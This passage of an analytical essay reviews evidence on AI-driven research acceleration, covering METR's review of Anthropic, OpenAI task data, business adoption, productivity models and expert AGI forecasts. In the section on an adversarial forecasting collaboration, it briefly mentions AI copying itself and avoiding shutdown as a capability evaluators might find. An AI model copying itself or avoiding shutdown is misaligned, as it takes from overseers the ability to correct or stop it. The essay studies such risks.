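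The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to the pace of research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra went further, reading METR's report and Anthropic's policy to mean that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had already been crossed.

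Anthropic also published an R&D Automation Index in September, which rates how much of the company's AI research Claude does and who directs the work. The share that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. According to Naam, Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the tasks and does none of them fully autonomously.

This index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If Claude took over 26% of the work and finished it instantly, and nothing else changed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, because people have to supervise the work it leads. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, and a newer model might judge Claude's role more generously than a person would. The rise is probably too large to be explained entirely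 by more generous ratings, but an outsider can't rule out that they explain a good part of it.

Anthropic has reasons either to overstate or to understate the pace of progress. It was preparing to sell shares to the public in November, and rapid progress would appeal to investors, but it was also calling for the industry to slow down and had its own safety thresholds to consider. McCandlish said on 5 November that the company would publish its own analysis of the pace "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its safety policy.

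### OpenAI's record of real tasks

In a September post on research acceleration, OpenAI reported how often its models completed real research tasks between January and July 2026, with and without human help. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would need to do them. In a November update, OpenAI extended the data to October.

Naam concluded from the first release that the models' real time horizon appeared to be flat and at least an order of magnitude shorter than tests suggested. The models succeeded without help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time was roughly 15 minutes over the whole period, and July was no better than average. Epoch's rule of thumb for converting index scores into time horizons predicts about 4 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and about 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

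Naam placed this on a scale of five types of self-improvement. In the first, AI makes human researchers more productive. The next three involve increasing autonomy, but research still gets harder. In the fifth, returns accelerate and the process runs away. He sees real progress on the first two, since AI helps researchers and strong models can improve smaller ones, but no clear evidence yet of the third. A machine that improved itself without help would have to complete long chains of research tasks reliably, and he thinks OpenAI's data show that AI isn't close to doing this.

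Using OpenAI's longer series, Naam rightly changed his description from "flat" to growing far more slowly than forecasts implied. The choice of an 80% success rate also matters. Success on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October, but that barely changes the 80% horizon, which is about 15 minutes.

Short tasks might improve so little partly because many of the remaining failures aren't the model's fault. Suppose 15 of every 100 short tasks fail, 10 of them because the request was unclear or a tool broke. A new model that makes half as many mistakes would still fail 12 or 13. Naam adjusts for such failures to get his figure of 16 minutes, and says the adjustment hardly changes his conclusions. But he has to estimate how many there are, and near the 80% line a small change in the success rate can change the horizon a lot.

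### Do the two companies' data conflict?

AI can speed up research considerably without working alone for long, so Anthropic's pace could double even if its models can be trusted on their own for only a quarter of an hour. Suppose a researcher divides 450 minutes of work into thirty 15-minute tasks. She gives each task to an agent, spends four minutes writing instructions and checking the result, and redoes the four tasks that fail herself. The work takes her 180 minutes, so she is 2.5 times as fast. Real research doesn't divide so neatly, and she could lose days to a mistake she misses. Still, METR heard at Anthropic that most of the gain came from people working with AI, as in this example.

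METR's index and OpenAI's task records mostly measure different things. The index shows how fast finished models improve on gradable tests, and the task records show how much of a researcher's work AI can take over unsupervised. OpenAI's data are good evidence that AI cannot yet run a research programme without people, but much weaker evidence about whether AI has doubled the speed of a programme that people run.

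A comparison of the two companies' indexes poses a bigger problem for METR's interpretation. OpenAI's version rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, while Anthropic's rose by about 29. OpenAI's researchers have strong coding agents too, so if those agents account for most of Anthropic's acceleration, OpenAI should have accelerated as well. Instead, it is still improving at about the pace the industry has kept since 2024. Anthropic may have been catching up, as nostalgebraist suggests. OpenAI's figure may leave out its newest unreleased models, or the two companies may score their models differently. It is also possible that AI has sped up both companies, but that OpenAI was further along with reasoning training and would otherwise have slowed down. Nobody outside the companies has the data to choose between these explanations.

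### What outsiders would need

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could state its main conclusions, disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence, and list what it could and couldn't discuss. METR also said that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine them. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR thinks ideal.

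McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said that explaining what drives the speed-up would give rivals "a roadmap" for going faster. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and thinks other companies should match OpenAI's openness. McCandlish's reason is a good one for hiding research methods but a weaker one for hiding growth rates, because a rival learns little about how to build a better model from knowing how much Anthropic's training compute grew.

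Anthropic could therefore publish a lot without giving away its methods. If it released every model's index score and completion date, along with the list of tests behind the scores, anyone could recalculate the 1.9 and see which choices lower it to 1.1. Publishing yearly growth in staff, training compute and research compute as ratios would let economists check how much those inputs explain. A second group of evaluators could examine the unredacted evidence without first seeing METR's answer. Anthropic could also release the redacted material after a year or so, when most of it would no longer help a competitor.

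For real tasks, OpenAI's format is a good start, and Google has published a similar chart for a single period. Both would be more useful if independent experts timed a random sample of the tasks, and if the companies reported separately how many failed because of unclear requests or broken tools. Code counts also need correcting. A company could have an AI delete every line it can from samples of old and new code without changing what the programs do, then compare how much is left.

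None of this would show how fast Anthropic would work without AI. To find out, the company would have to withhold AI from some randomly chosen projects, or at least give some teams an older model, and it has little reason to slow itself down to measure this. As an easier check, Anthropic and METR could publish now what they expect the index to be in a year, both if AI keeps speeding up the research and if it doesn't.

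## Adoption and economic effects so far

Even if AI has doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, that hasn't changed most of the economy. Before a hospital or a bank can benefit from a better model, somebody has to turn it into a product, and the staff have to learn to use it. Some people therefore expect very capable AI soon but a transformed economy only decades later. Data on adoption, productivity and jobs test their view more directly than anything measured inside an AI company.

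### Four stages between a model and its effects

The best-known case for slow change comes from the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay that they have since extended in a newsletter of the same name. By "normal" they don't mean unimportant, since they compare AI to electricity. They mean that it has to pass through the same stages as earlier technologies, each with its own speed limit:

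1. Researchers develop a method, such as the language model. Hard research problems set the pace.
2. Companies build products on it, such as an AI code editor. A model that usually does a task correctly may still be too unreliable to sell.
3. People start using the products. Habits change slowly, and hardly anyone used OpenAI's "thinking" models in the first year, until GPT-5 began choosing them automatically.
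4. Organisations, industries and laws change to make full use of the technology. This often requires many parties to agree, which is why air traffic control still relies on equipment from the middle of the twentieth century.

Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* use the electrification of factories as an example of the fourth stage. Factory owners at first replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and gained little. The large gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor around the flow of work.

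A later guide to AI as Normal Technology stresses that it expects slow effects even if AI keeps improving quickly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of its view. It applies the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement, arguing that an AI can't remove external obstacles by improving its own design.

That argument is much stronger for the economy than for AI research. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as it is ready, without waiting for customers or regulators. The company may still run short of compute or good judgement, but those aren't adoption problems.

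*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan as expecting gradual progress to something like AGI over the next few decades, and objects that "normal" is the wrong word for that. On this reading, his main disagreement with forecasters who expect faster progress is about timing. But he and Kapoor also call superintelligence "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined", so they also disagree with those forecasters about whether it is possible, at least under some definitions.

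### Could AI do the adapting itself?

One reply is that sufficiently capable AI would speed up the later stages too. An AI that could do any job a person can do from a laptop could connect itself to a company's old databases, rewrite its procedures, train its staff and fill in the regulator's forms. OpenAI now sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to do some of this, and such an AI could take over much of the engineers' work. Entrepreneurs could also build new companies around AI without waiting for old ones to reorganise.

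There is some early evidence of this at the product stage. *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026*, a summary by the software vendor Fullstory, cites a 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with AI coding tools.

The reply is weaker for the fourth stage. An AI might design a new air traffic control system in a week, but somebody would still have to test it with real aircraft, pay for the equipment and persuade every airport to switch on schedule. So the two sides disagree partly about how much of the economy works like air traffic control rather than like an office that can change its software without asking anyone. Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that slow adoption doesn't prevent misuse, because attackers can use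 AI without first reorganising a company.

### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the results by the consultant Kent Applied, shows the share that had used it rising from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. Businesses predicted the growth fairly well. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, 18% of firms used AI between November and January, and firms expected the share to reach 22% within six months. By July it was between 21% and 22%.

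Changes to the survey question make comparisons over longer periods misleading. Until November 2025, the survey asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about any business function. About 12% of firms with at least 250 employees answered yes in September 2025, and about 30% answered yes to the broader question by February 2026 (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). Much of that increase must be due to the wording.

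An executive order renamed AI "Super Intelligence" in federal documents, and the Census Bureau began using the new name in its question about business use on 19 October 2026. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that "do not know" answers rose from 9.6% to 13.9% in the first survey with the new wording, though nobody has shown that the new name caused the increase. The share answering yes fell to 24.2%, then rose to 25.0% in the next survey.

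Other sources give far higher figures for adoption:

- St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) says more than half of businesses were paying for AI by September. The data appear to come from Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards, whose customers may not be typical.
- Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI.
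- The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 graduates of the bank's own programme for small businesses.

The Census figure is lower partly because it counts every firm equally, regardless of size. Weighting by employment raises the working paper's figure from 18% to 32%. Adoption also varies by industry. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports rates in early May of about 40% in the information sector and 14% in retail. Large firms also have higher adoption rates in OECD countries as a group, at 52% in 2025 compared with 20% for all firms, according to OECD figures reported in Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026).

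Most firms that use AI haven't reorganised much around it. In the Census working paper, 57% of firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions. Executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Only about 15% of the businesses in the Goldman Sachs survey had fully integrated AI into their core operations. In Kapoor and Narayanan's scheme, many firms have reached the third stage but few the fourth.

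AI use within firms is growing much faster than the number of firms using AI. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports that weekly requests to its large reasoning models rose 3.5-fold per active business user between 20 April and 22 November 2026, while total requests per user rose 1.4-fold. Over roughly the same period, the Census share of firms using AI rose from 19.8% to 25.0%. OpenAI's data cover only its own customers, but they suggest that counting firms misses most of the recent growth in AI use.

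### More code, but not much more software

Programmers have adopted AI more than workers in most other jobs, so their work gives early evidence of what happens after adoption. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had AI.

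The gains shrink at each step from writing code to releasing a program. The table shows the combined effect of adopting three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

| What they measured | Level compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 times |
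| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort of only 0.25. At that value, if the two had equal weight in a single step, even an unlimited supply of AI-written code could raise output by no more than 26%.

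The study also covered four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps had not. Either many of the additional apps were poor or users hadn't found them yet. The study leaves out most software that companies write for themselves, which may be where AI helps most. It is also observational, so developers who adopted AI may have differed from the comparison group in ways that matching didn't remove.

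Earlier research also showed a gap between activity and output. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States, while code contributions had risen by only 3.6%. These figures support Nate Rush's doubts about Anthropic's code counts.

### Revenue, productivity and jobs

Customers value AI enough to pay for it, and AI revenue has grown far faster than the number of adopters. OpenAI's annualised revenue, which projects recent revenue over a full year, passed $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion in September 2026 in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026). Anthropic's was above $65 billion at the end of July, according to a source cited in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue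 run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026).

If both reports are right, the two companies together take in about $135 billion a year, some of it from abroad, which is equal to roughly 0.4% of American GDP. If their revenue tripled every year, it would exceed a tenth of today's GDP in three years. So either revenue growth will slow a lot or AI will soon be a visible part of the economy.

Customers' profits have changed less. In McKinsey's survey for *The state of AI in 2026*, only 37% of respondents reported any positive effect on operating profit, the same share as a year earlier. Among respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion, the share scaling up AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, but it stayed at 22% among those from smaller organisations.

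US productivity growth has been good but not extraordinary. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Annualised growth for that quarter alone was 3.6%, according to the Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), but quarterly figures are unreliable, and the Bureau had just revised its second-quarter figure from 1.4% to 2.1%.

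Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. The later period began about three years before ChatGPT appeared, so AI can't explain all of the improvement. Labour's share of output also fell to 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. So two of Nordhaus's signs of an approaching singularity have appeared in mild form, though either could have other causes.

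There is little sign of mass unemployment. American employers had 7.5 million job openings in September, and layoffs were little changed. The Census working paper found that AI had led to job cuts at only 2% of firms. Young workers may be an exception. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Some of that gap could come from a wider slump in technology hiring, since many of those jobs are in software.

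### Why economists' estimates differ so much

The economist Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, estimates that AI will raise total productivity by at most about 0.66% over ten years. He starts from studies suggesting that AI could do or assist with about 19.9% of work, measured by its economic value. He assumes that companies will find this profitable for 23% of that work within the decade. AI would then affect about 4.6% of all work. Early experiments with AI tools suggest labour savings of about 27%, which is about 14.4% of the total cost of those tasks, since labour accounts for only part of the cost. The gain is therefore:

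0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

More optimistic inputs would raise the estimate without producing explosive growth. If companies could profitably use AI for all of the exposed work, the gain would be 2.9%. If they could use it for *all* work with the same savings, the gain would be about 14%, or a little over 1% a year for a decade. The gains stay modest because the calculation treats AI as a tool that makes existing work somewhat cheaper.

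In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu ask what would happen if AI could replace most human labour. Today, a country can quickly build more machines but not more workers. If machines account for 40% of production and people for 60%, doubling the machines alone raises output by about 32%. If the country can also build AI workers, doubling both machines and workers doubles output, and the extra income can pay for the next doubling.

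Suppose a server that runs one AI worker costs $100,000, and the worker earns $60,000 a year after running costs. If the owners reinvest half of that, the AI workforce grows by 30% a year for as long as earnings per worker hold up. Erdil and Besiroglu call economic growth explosive at about that rate, which is roughly ten times the present one. The growing workforce could speed this up further by discovering better technology. Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth plausible but don't think high confidence is warranted, because regulation, physical bottlenecks or slow automation could prevent it.

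Acemoglu's calculations and those of Erdil and Besiroglu could both be right, since they describe different kinds of AI. Acemoglu estimates what tools like those of the early 2020s might do in ten years, while Erdil and Besiroglu consider AI that can do most jobs. Someone who expects such AI by 2030 has little reason to rely on Acemoglu's 0.66% estimate.

Business leaders' expectations are closer to Acemoglu's. Nine in ten executives in the four-country survey said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Per year, that is about seven times Acemoglu's rate, though firms' estimates of their own productivity aren't strictly comparable with his measure.

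Amdahl's law can apply to the whole economy as well as to research. If every product needs automated and human work in fixed proportions, and a fifth of the work still needs people, output can rise at most fivefold. The table shows the economy's average growth rate on the way to that limit, depending on how long automation takes.

| Work that still needs people | Highest possible output | Yearly growth if it takes 5 years | If it takes 20 years | If it takes 50 years |
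|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 15% | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 5 times | 38% | 8.4% | 3.3% |
| 5% | 20 times | 82% | 16% | 6.2% |

Even if people still did a fifth of the work, automating the rest in five years would produce explosive growth of more than 30% a year, while automating it over fifty years would look like an ordinary boom. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about speed limits may therefore matter more than the exact share of work that AI can't do.

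The fixed proportions are an extreme assumption. Customers could buy more of what AI makes cheaply and less of what needs people, which would raise the limit. But the GitHub results suggest that, at least in software, AI's work is still a poor substitute for the human steps that follow it.

### What slow growth can rule out

If AI were already transforming the economy, productivity should be growing much faster than 2% a year, and more than one executive in ten should have noticed an effect. The data are therefore strong evidence against claims that the transformation is under way, but much weaker evidence against forecasts that it will begin in 2028 or 2030, because forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion to start inside AI companies also expect the rest of the economy to look fairly ordinary until then.

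GDP is also a poor way to detect an explosion in AI research. National statisticians generally value the research a company does for its own use by what it costs. If AI made a laboratory's research ten times as productive on the same budget, measured investment in research wouldn't change. The effect would show up in GDP only once the company sold better products or its customers produced more with them.

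Economic data would be a much better test once companies had AI that could reliably do most office jobs. If such AI had been sold cheaply for five years and productivity were still growing at 2% a year, Kapoor and Narayanan would have strong evidence for their speed limits, and Erdil and Besiroglu's mechanism would look much less plausible. OpenAI's records of its agents' work show that the AI now on sale isn't reliable enough for that test.

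## Surveys, forecasting panels and prediction platforms

Until that economic test is possible, researchers can ask people who follow AI closely what they expect. Most of those who doubt that AGI is near seem to expect it later rather than never, though a survey can't show whether a singularity is possible.

### How many say "never"

Respondents to most surveys give a year, or the probability that AI will reach some level by a given year, and don't have the option of answering "never". The news site Cybernews included that option when it polled 103 published AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), four of them (3.9%) said that AGI cannot be built, and three (2.9%) said that AI will never improve itself recursively.

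If the 103 were a random sample of AI researchers, the true share who think AGI is impossible would probably be between 1.5% and 10%. The sample may not be random, because people who think AGI is nonsense have less reason to fill in a survey about it. Still, 52.4% of the same researchers said AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, so LeCun's view that present methods fall short was about 13 times as common as Landgrebe and Smith's view that no method will work.

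The poll's results also depend heavily on the definition of AGI. Cybernews described AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it wasn't trained for, at least as well as a well-trained person. By that definition, 22.3% of respondents thought AGI already existed, and another 24.3% expected it within two years.

"Never" answers are hard to see in larger surveys. In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It asked some of them how many years it would be until there was a 50% chance that machines could do every human occupation. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the raw answers. The median was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years. Since 85% of the answers were 200 years or less, the others must have averaged more than five million. One or two enormous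 answers could produce that average, and the people who gave them probably meant "never".

AI Impacts then fits each person's answers to a smooth curve that must eventually reach 100%. The curve turns "never" into a very late date, so the published results can't show how many respondents think full automation is impossible.

### The chance of AGI before 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", who have good records on short-range questions in forecasting tournaments. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Institute asked the panel how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panellists would agree that AGI exists. Its definition of AGI was much stricter than Cybernews's. The system must be on sale and must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical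 occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave this an 80% chance. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

It is tempting to quote 2050 as the panel's date for AGI, but that date assumes AGI will arrive, and be recognised, before 2100. To get the overall probability by a given year, we have to multiply by 0.8:

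| By the end of | Probability if panellists agree on AGI before 2100 | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median is about 2057. This date is approximate because it combines medians from separate questions and assumes the probability rises evenly between those two years. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a conditional median of 2047, so their unconditional median is later than 2047.

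The other 20% includes the chance that AGI arrives in 2120, that a war or a ban stops the research, or that AI meets the definition but half the panel won't call it AGI, so it is not the probability that AGI is impossible. A panellist who was certain of AGI by 2045 could still answer 80% if she expected her colleagues to disagree about whether it had arrived. The Institute had earlier revised both its first report on the panel and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* after critics raised a similar problem with how it presented forecasts of what panellists would later agree on.

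The panel's other answers suggest that AI could transform society before half the panel agrees that AGI exists. The experts gave an average probability of 35% that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. Yet the calculation above gives AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039. Either many experts think AI can have such effects without meeting the Institute's definition, or they answered the two questions in different frames of mind. (One figure is also an average while the other combines medians, which could account for some of the difference.)

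A median also shows little about how much the panellists agree. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, analysed the panel's first forecasts and found that about half of the variation came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. For example, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. But a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes. Most of the panel's forecasts implied far slower progress than the heads of AI companies were predicting.

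### The 2022 tournament

The Institute had asked about AGI before, in a four-month tournament in 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. They worked in teams, and the rules rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive reasons. One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the Institute, gives these medians:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
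|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |

Only 27 to 32 superforecasters and 12 to 15 experts answered this question. The two groups' median forecasts differed by a factor of two for 2050 but by only about ten percentage points for 2100, as one would expect if they disagreed mostly about when AGI would arrive rather than whether it was possible. However, a forecaster who thought AGI impossible would hardly affect a median.

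The forecasts depended heavily on the wording. After the tournament, the Institute asked about AGI again, defining it as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly. The median superforecaster gave that a 13% chance by 2070, lower than the 20.5% for Bostrom's announcement by 2050. A larger group of superforecasters answered the later question, so some of the difference may come from who took part. But Bostrom could also announce AGI while AI still fell well short of replacing every worker.

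Another pair of answers in the follow-up survey is more clearly inconsistent. Superforecasters gave a median probability of 3.8% to transformative AI by 2070, defined as any scenario in which world output in some year is more than 15% above its previous record. When asked whether world output would ever grow that much by 2100, in a question that didn't use the words "transformative AI", they gave a median of 3%. The experts' medians were 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the second probability can't be lower than the first. Both groups apparently gave the same event a higher probability when it was called "transformative AI".

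### Tasks, occupations and a gap of decades

AI Impacts has run its survey four times, using two descriptions of human-level AI. In the task version, unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and in the occupation version, the same is true of every occupation. Both describe what will be feasible, not what firms will adopt. The table shows when the combined forecast reached a 50% chance. The first three rows come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, and the last from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

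| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation. The occupation date should therefore be no later than the task date, but it is decades later, and Grace and colleagues don't know why. They note that only the task version included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation version also began with questions about specific jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and then people had to name an occupation that machines would be among the last to master. People who have just thought of a job that is very hard to automate will probably give a later date.

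AI Impacts also varied the form of the question. It randomly assigned half the respondents to give the year by which an event would reach a certain probability, and the other half to give the event's probability by a certain year. For the task version in 2023, the forecast reached 50% in 2040 among people asked for a year and in 2057 among people asked for a probability. That 17-year gap is larger than the change in the combined forecast between 2016 and 2023, even with all the progress in AI over those years.

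Repeated surveys can still show a change in opinion even if the wording biases every answer, as long as the wording stays the same. Between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT became famous, the task date moved 13 years earlier and the occupation date 48 years earlier. Both changes were statistically significant.

The gap between the task and occupation versions of the question makes any single date misleading. Adamczewski argues for combining the two versions and reporting a range. By his method, the median researcher in 2023 thought full automation was 20% likely by 2048, 50% likely by 2073 and 80% likely by 2103. He found that press reports and other writers quoted the task version, with its earlier date, far more often than the occupation version.

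His analysis also shows that researchers are divided about the long run. A quarter of them put the chance of full automation by 2103 at 25% or less, while at least another quarter were practically certain of it. For occupations alone, the forecasts for 2080 and 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%, so an average represents almost nobody's view.

### What they expect after human-level AI

AI Impacts, unusually, also asks about an intelligence explosion. It presented respondents with the argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent chose the middle option, an "even chance" (41–60%) that the argument was broadly correct.

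The forecasts for specific periods were more cautious. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would be dramatically faster two years after machines could do every task, and an 80% chance after thirty years. The median probability that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession was 10% after two years and 60% after thirty.

Most AI researchers therefore take the idea of superintelligence seriously but don't expect a take-off in a couple of years. Adding thirty years to the 2023 survey's task date of 2047 would put a 60% chance of superintelligence around 2077. Vinge thought that transition might take a day or two. Anyone who treats the AI Impacts date of 2042 or 2047 as the date of the singularity ignores these answers.

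*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 AI researchers. They largely agreed that AI agents would get better at coding, mathematics and eventually AI development, gradually turning from assistants into autonomous developers, but disagreed about what would happen next. Despite the uncertainty about an intelligence explosion, 20 of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

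### Metaculus

A survey records opinion at one moment. On the website Metaculus, anyone can enter a forecast and update it at any time, so the median changes as news comes in.

Metaculus has two well-known questions about when AGI will arrive. For the easier one, a single "weakly general" system must pass a Turing test, do well on a test of ambiguous sentences and a school mathematics exam, and learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. For the harder one, a system must pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to expose the machine, get strong results in programming and many academic subjects, and be able to assemble a complicated model car.

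According to Hadshar, the median dates in October 2022 were 2028 for the easier question and 2040 for the harder one. In late July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed August 2028 for the easier question, with about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the harder one, with about 1,900. The date for the easier question was about the same after nearly four years, but forecasters now expected the harder abilities to follow about four years later instead of about twelve.

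Grace and colleagues report that the median Metaculus forecast for AGI was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. If these figures are for the harder question, its median moved slightly later over the following year, even though AI's test scores were rising quickly.

Specific criteria make it easier to judge whether an event has happened, but they can also delay the answer for trivial reasons, such as an AI company having little commercial reason to test whether its best model can learn *Montezuma's Revenge*. Metaculus forecasters are volunteers, and people who expect AGI soon may be more interested in forecasting it, so the platform's forecasts may differ a lot from what AI researchers think.

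### What happened when opponents compared their reasons

In April and May 2023, the Institute recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about the danger from AI. The eleven who were worried were all experts in relevant fields. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for the questions that divided them. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in 2024, gives their median forecasts at the end:

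| Question | Worried group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100? | 88% | 90% |
| Will AI cause an existential catastrophe by 2100? | 20% | 0.12% |
| Will AI do severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years? | 40% | 30% |
| When will AI replace people as the main force shaping the future? | 2045 | 2450 |

The sceptics were slightly more confident than the worried group that powerful AI would arrive this century. Yet the two groups' probabilities of catastrophe by 2100 differed by a factor of more than 150, and their estimates of when AI would replace people as the main influence on events differed by 405 years. Someone can therefore think human-level AI is nearly certain and still expect people to remain the main influence for centuries. The Institute chose participants for their disagreement, so these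 figures don't show how common either view is.

The groups attributed the gap to disagreements about how long AI would take to get from that level to far beyond people in every relevant field, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Some sceptics also thought that machines would need strong physical abilities, or that many less common tasks would still require people. In the terms of the singularity debate, the groups disagreed far more about acceleration and spread than about possibility.

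The groups then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their forecasts the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. Progress in many AI capabilities and AI's near-term effects on the economy seemed to matter even less.

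That result is discouraging for anyone who hopes better charts will settle the argument. But METR hadn't yet published its first time horizons, and nobody in the project considered evidence like METR's report on Anthropic. And the question was about catastrophe. Evidence that AI had doubled the pace of research might change someone's date for superintelligence a lot without changing their view of human extinction much.

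After eight weeks, the sceptics had raised their forecast from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group had lowered theirs from 25% to 20%. Many participants said something other than the debate had changed their minds. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. The Institute attributes part of it to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group thought of the large mammals that died out when humans arrived. Both starting points are reasonable, and no fact about AI available by 2030 will show which is better.

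### How reliable are these forecasts?

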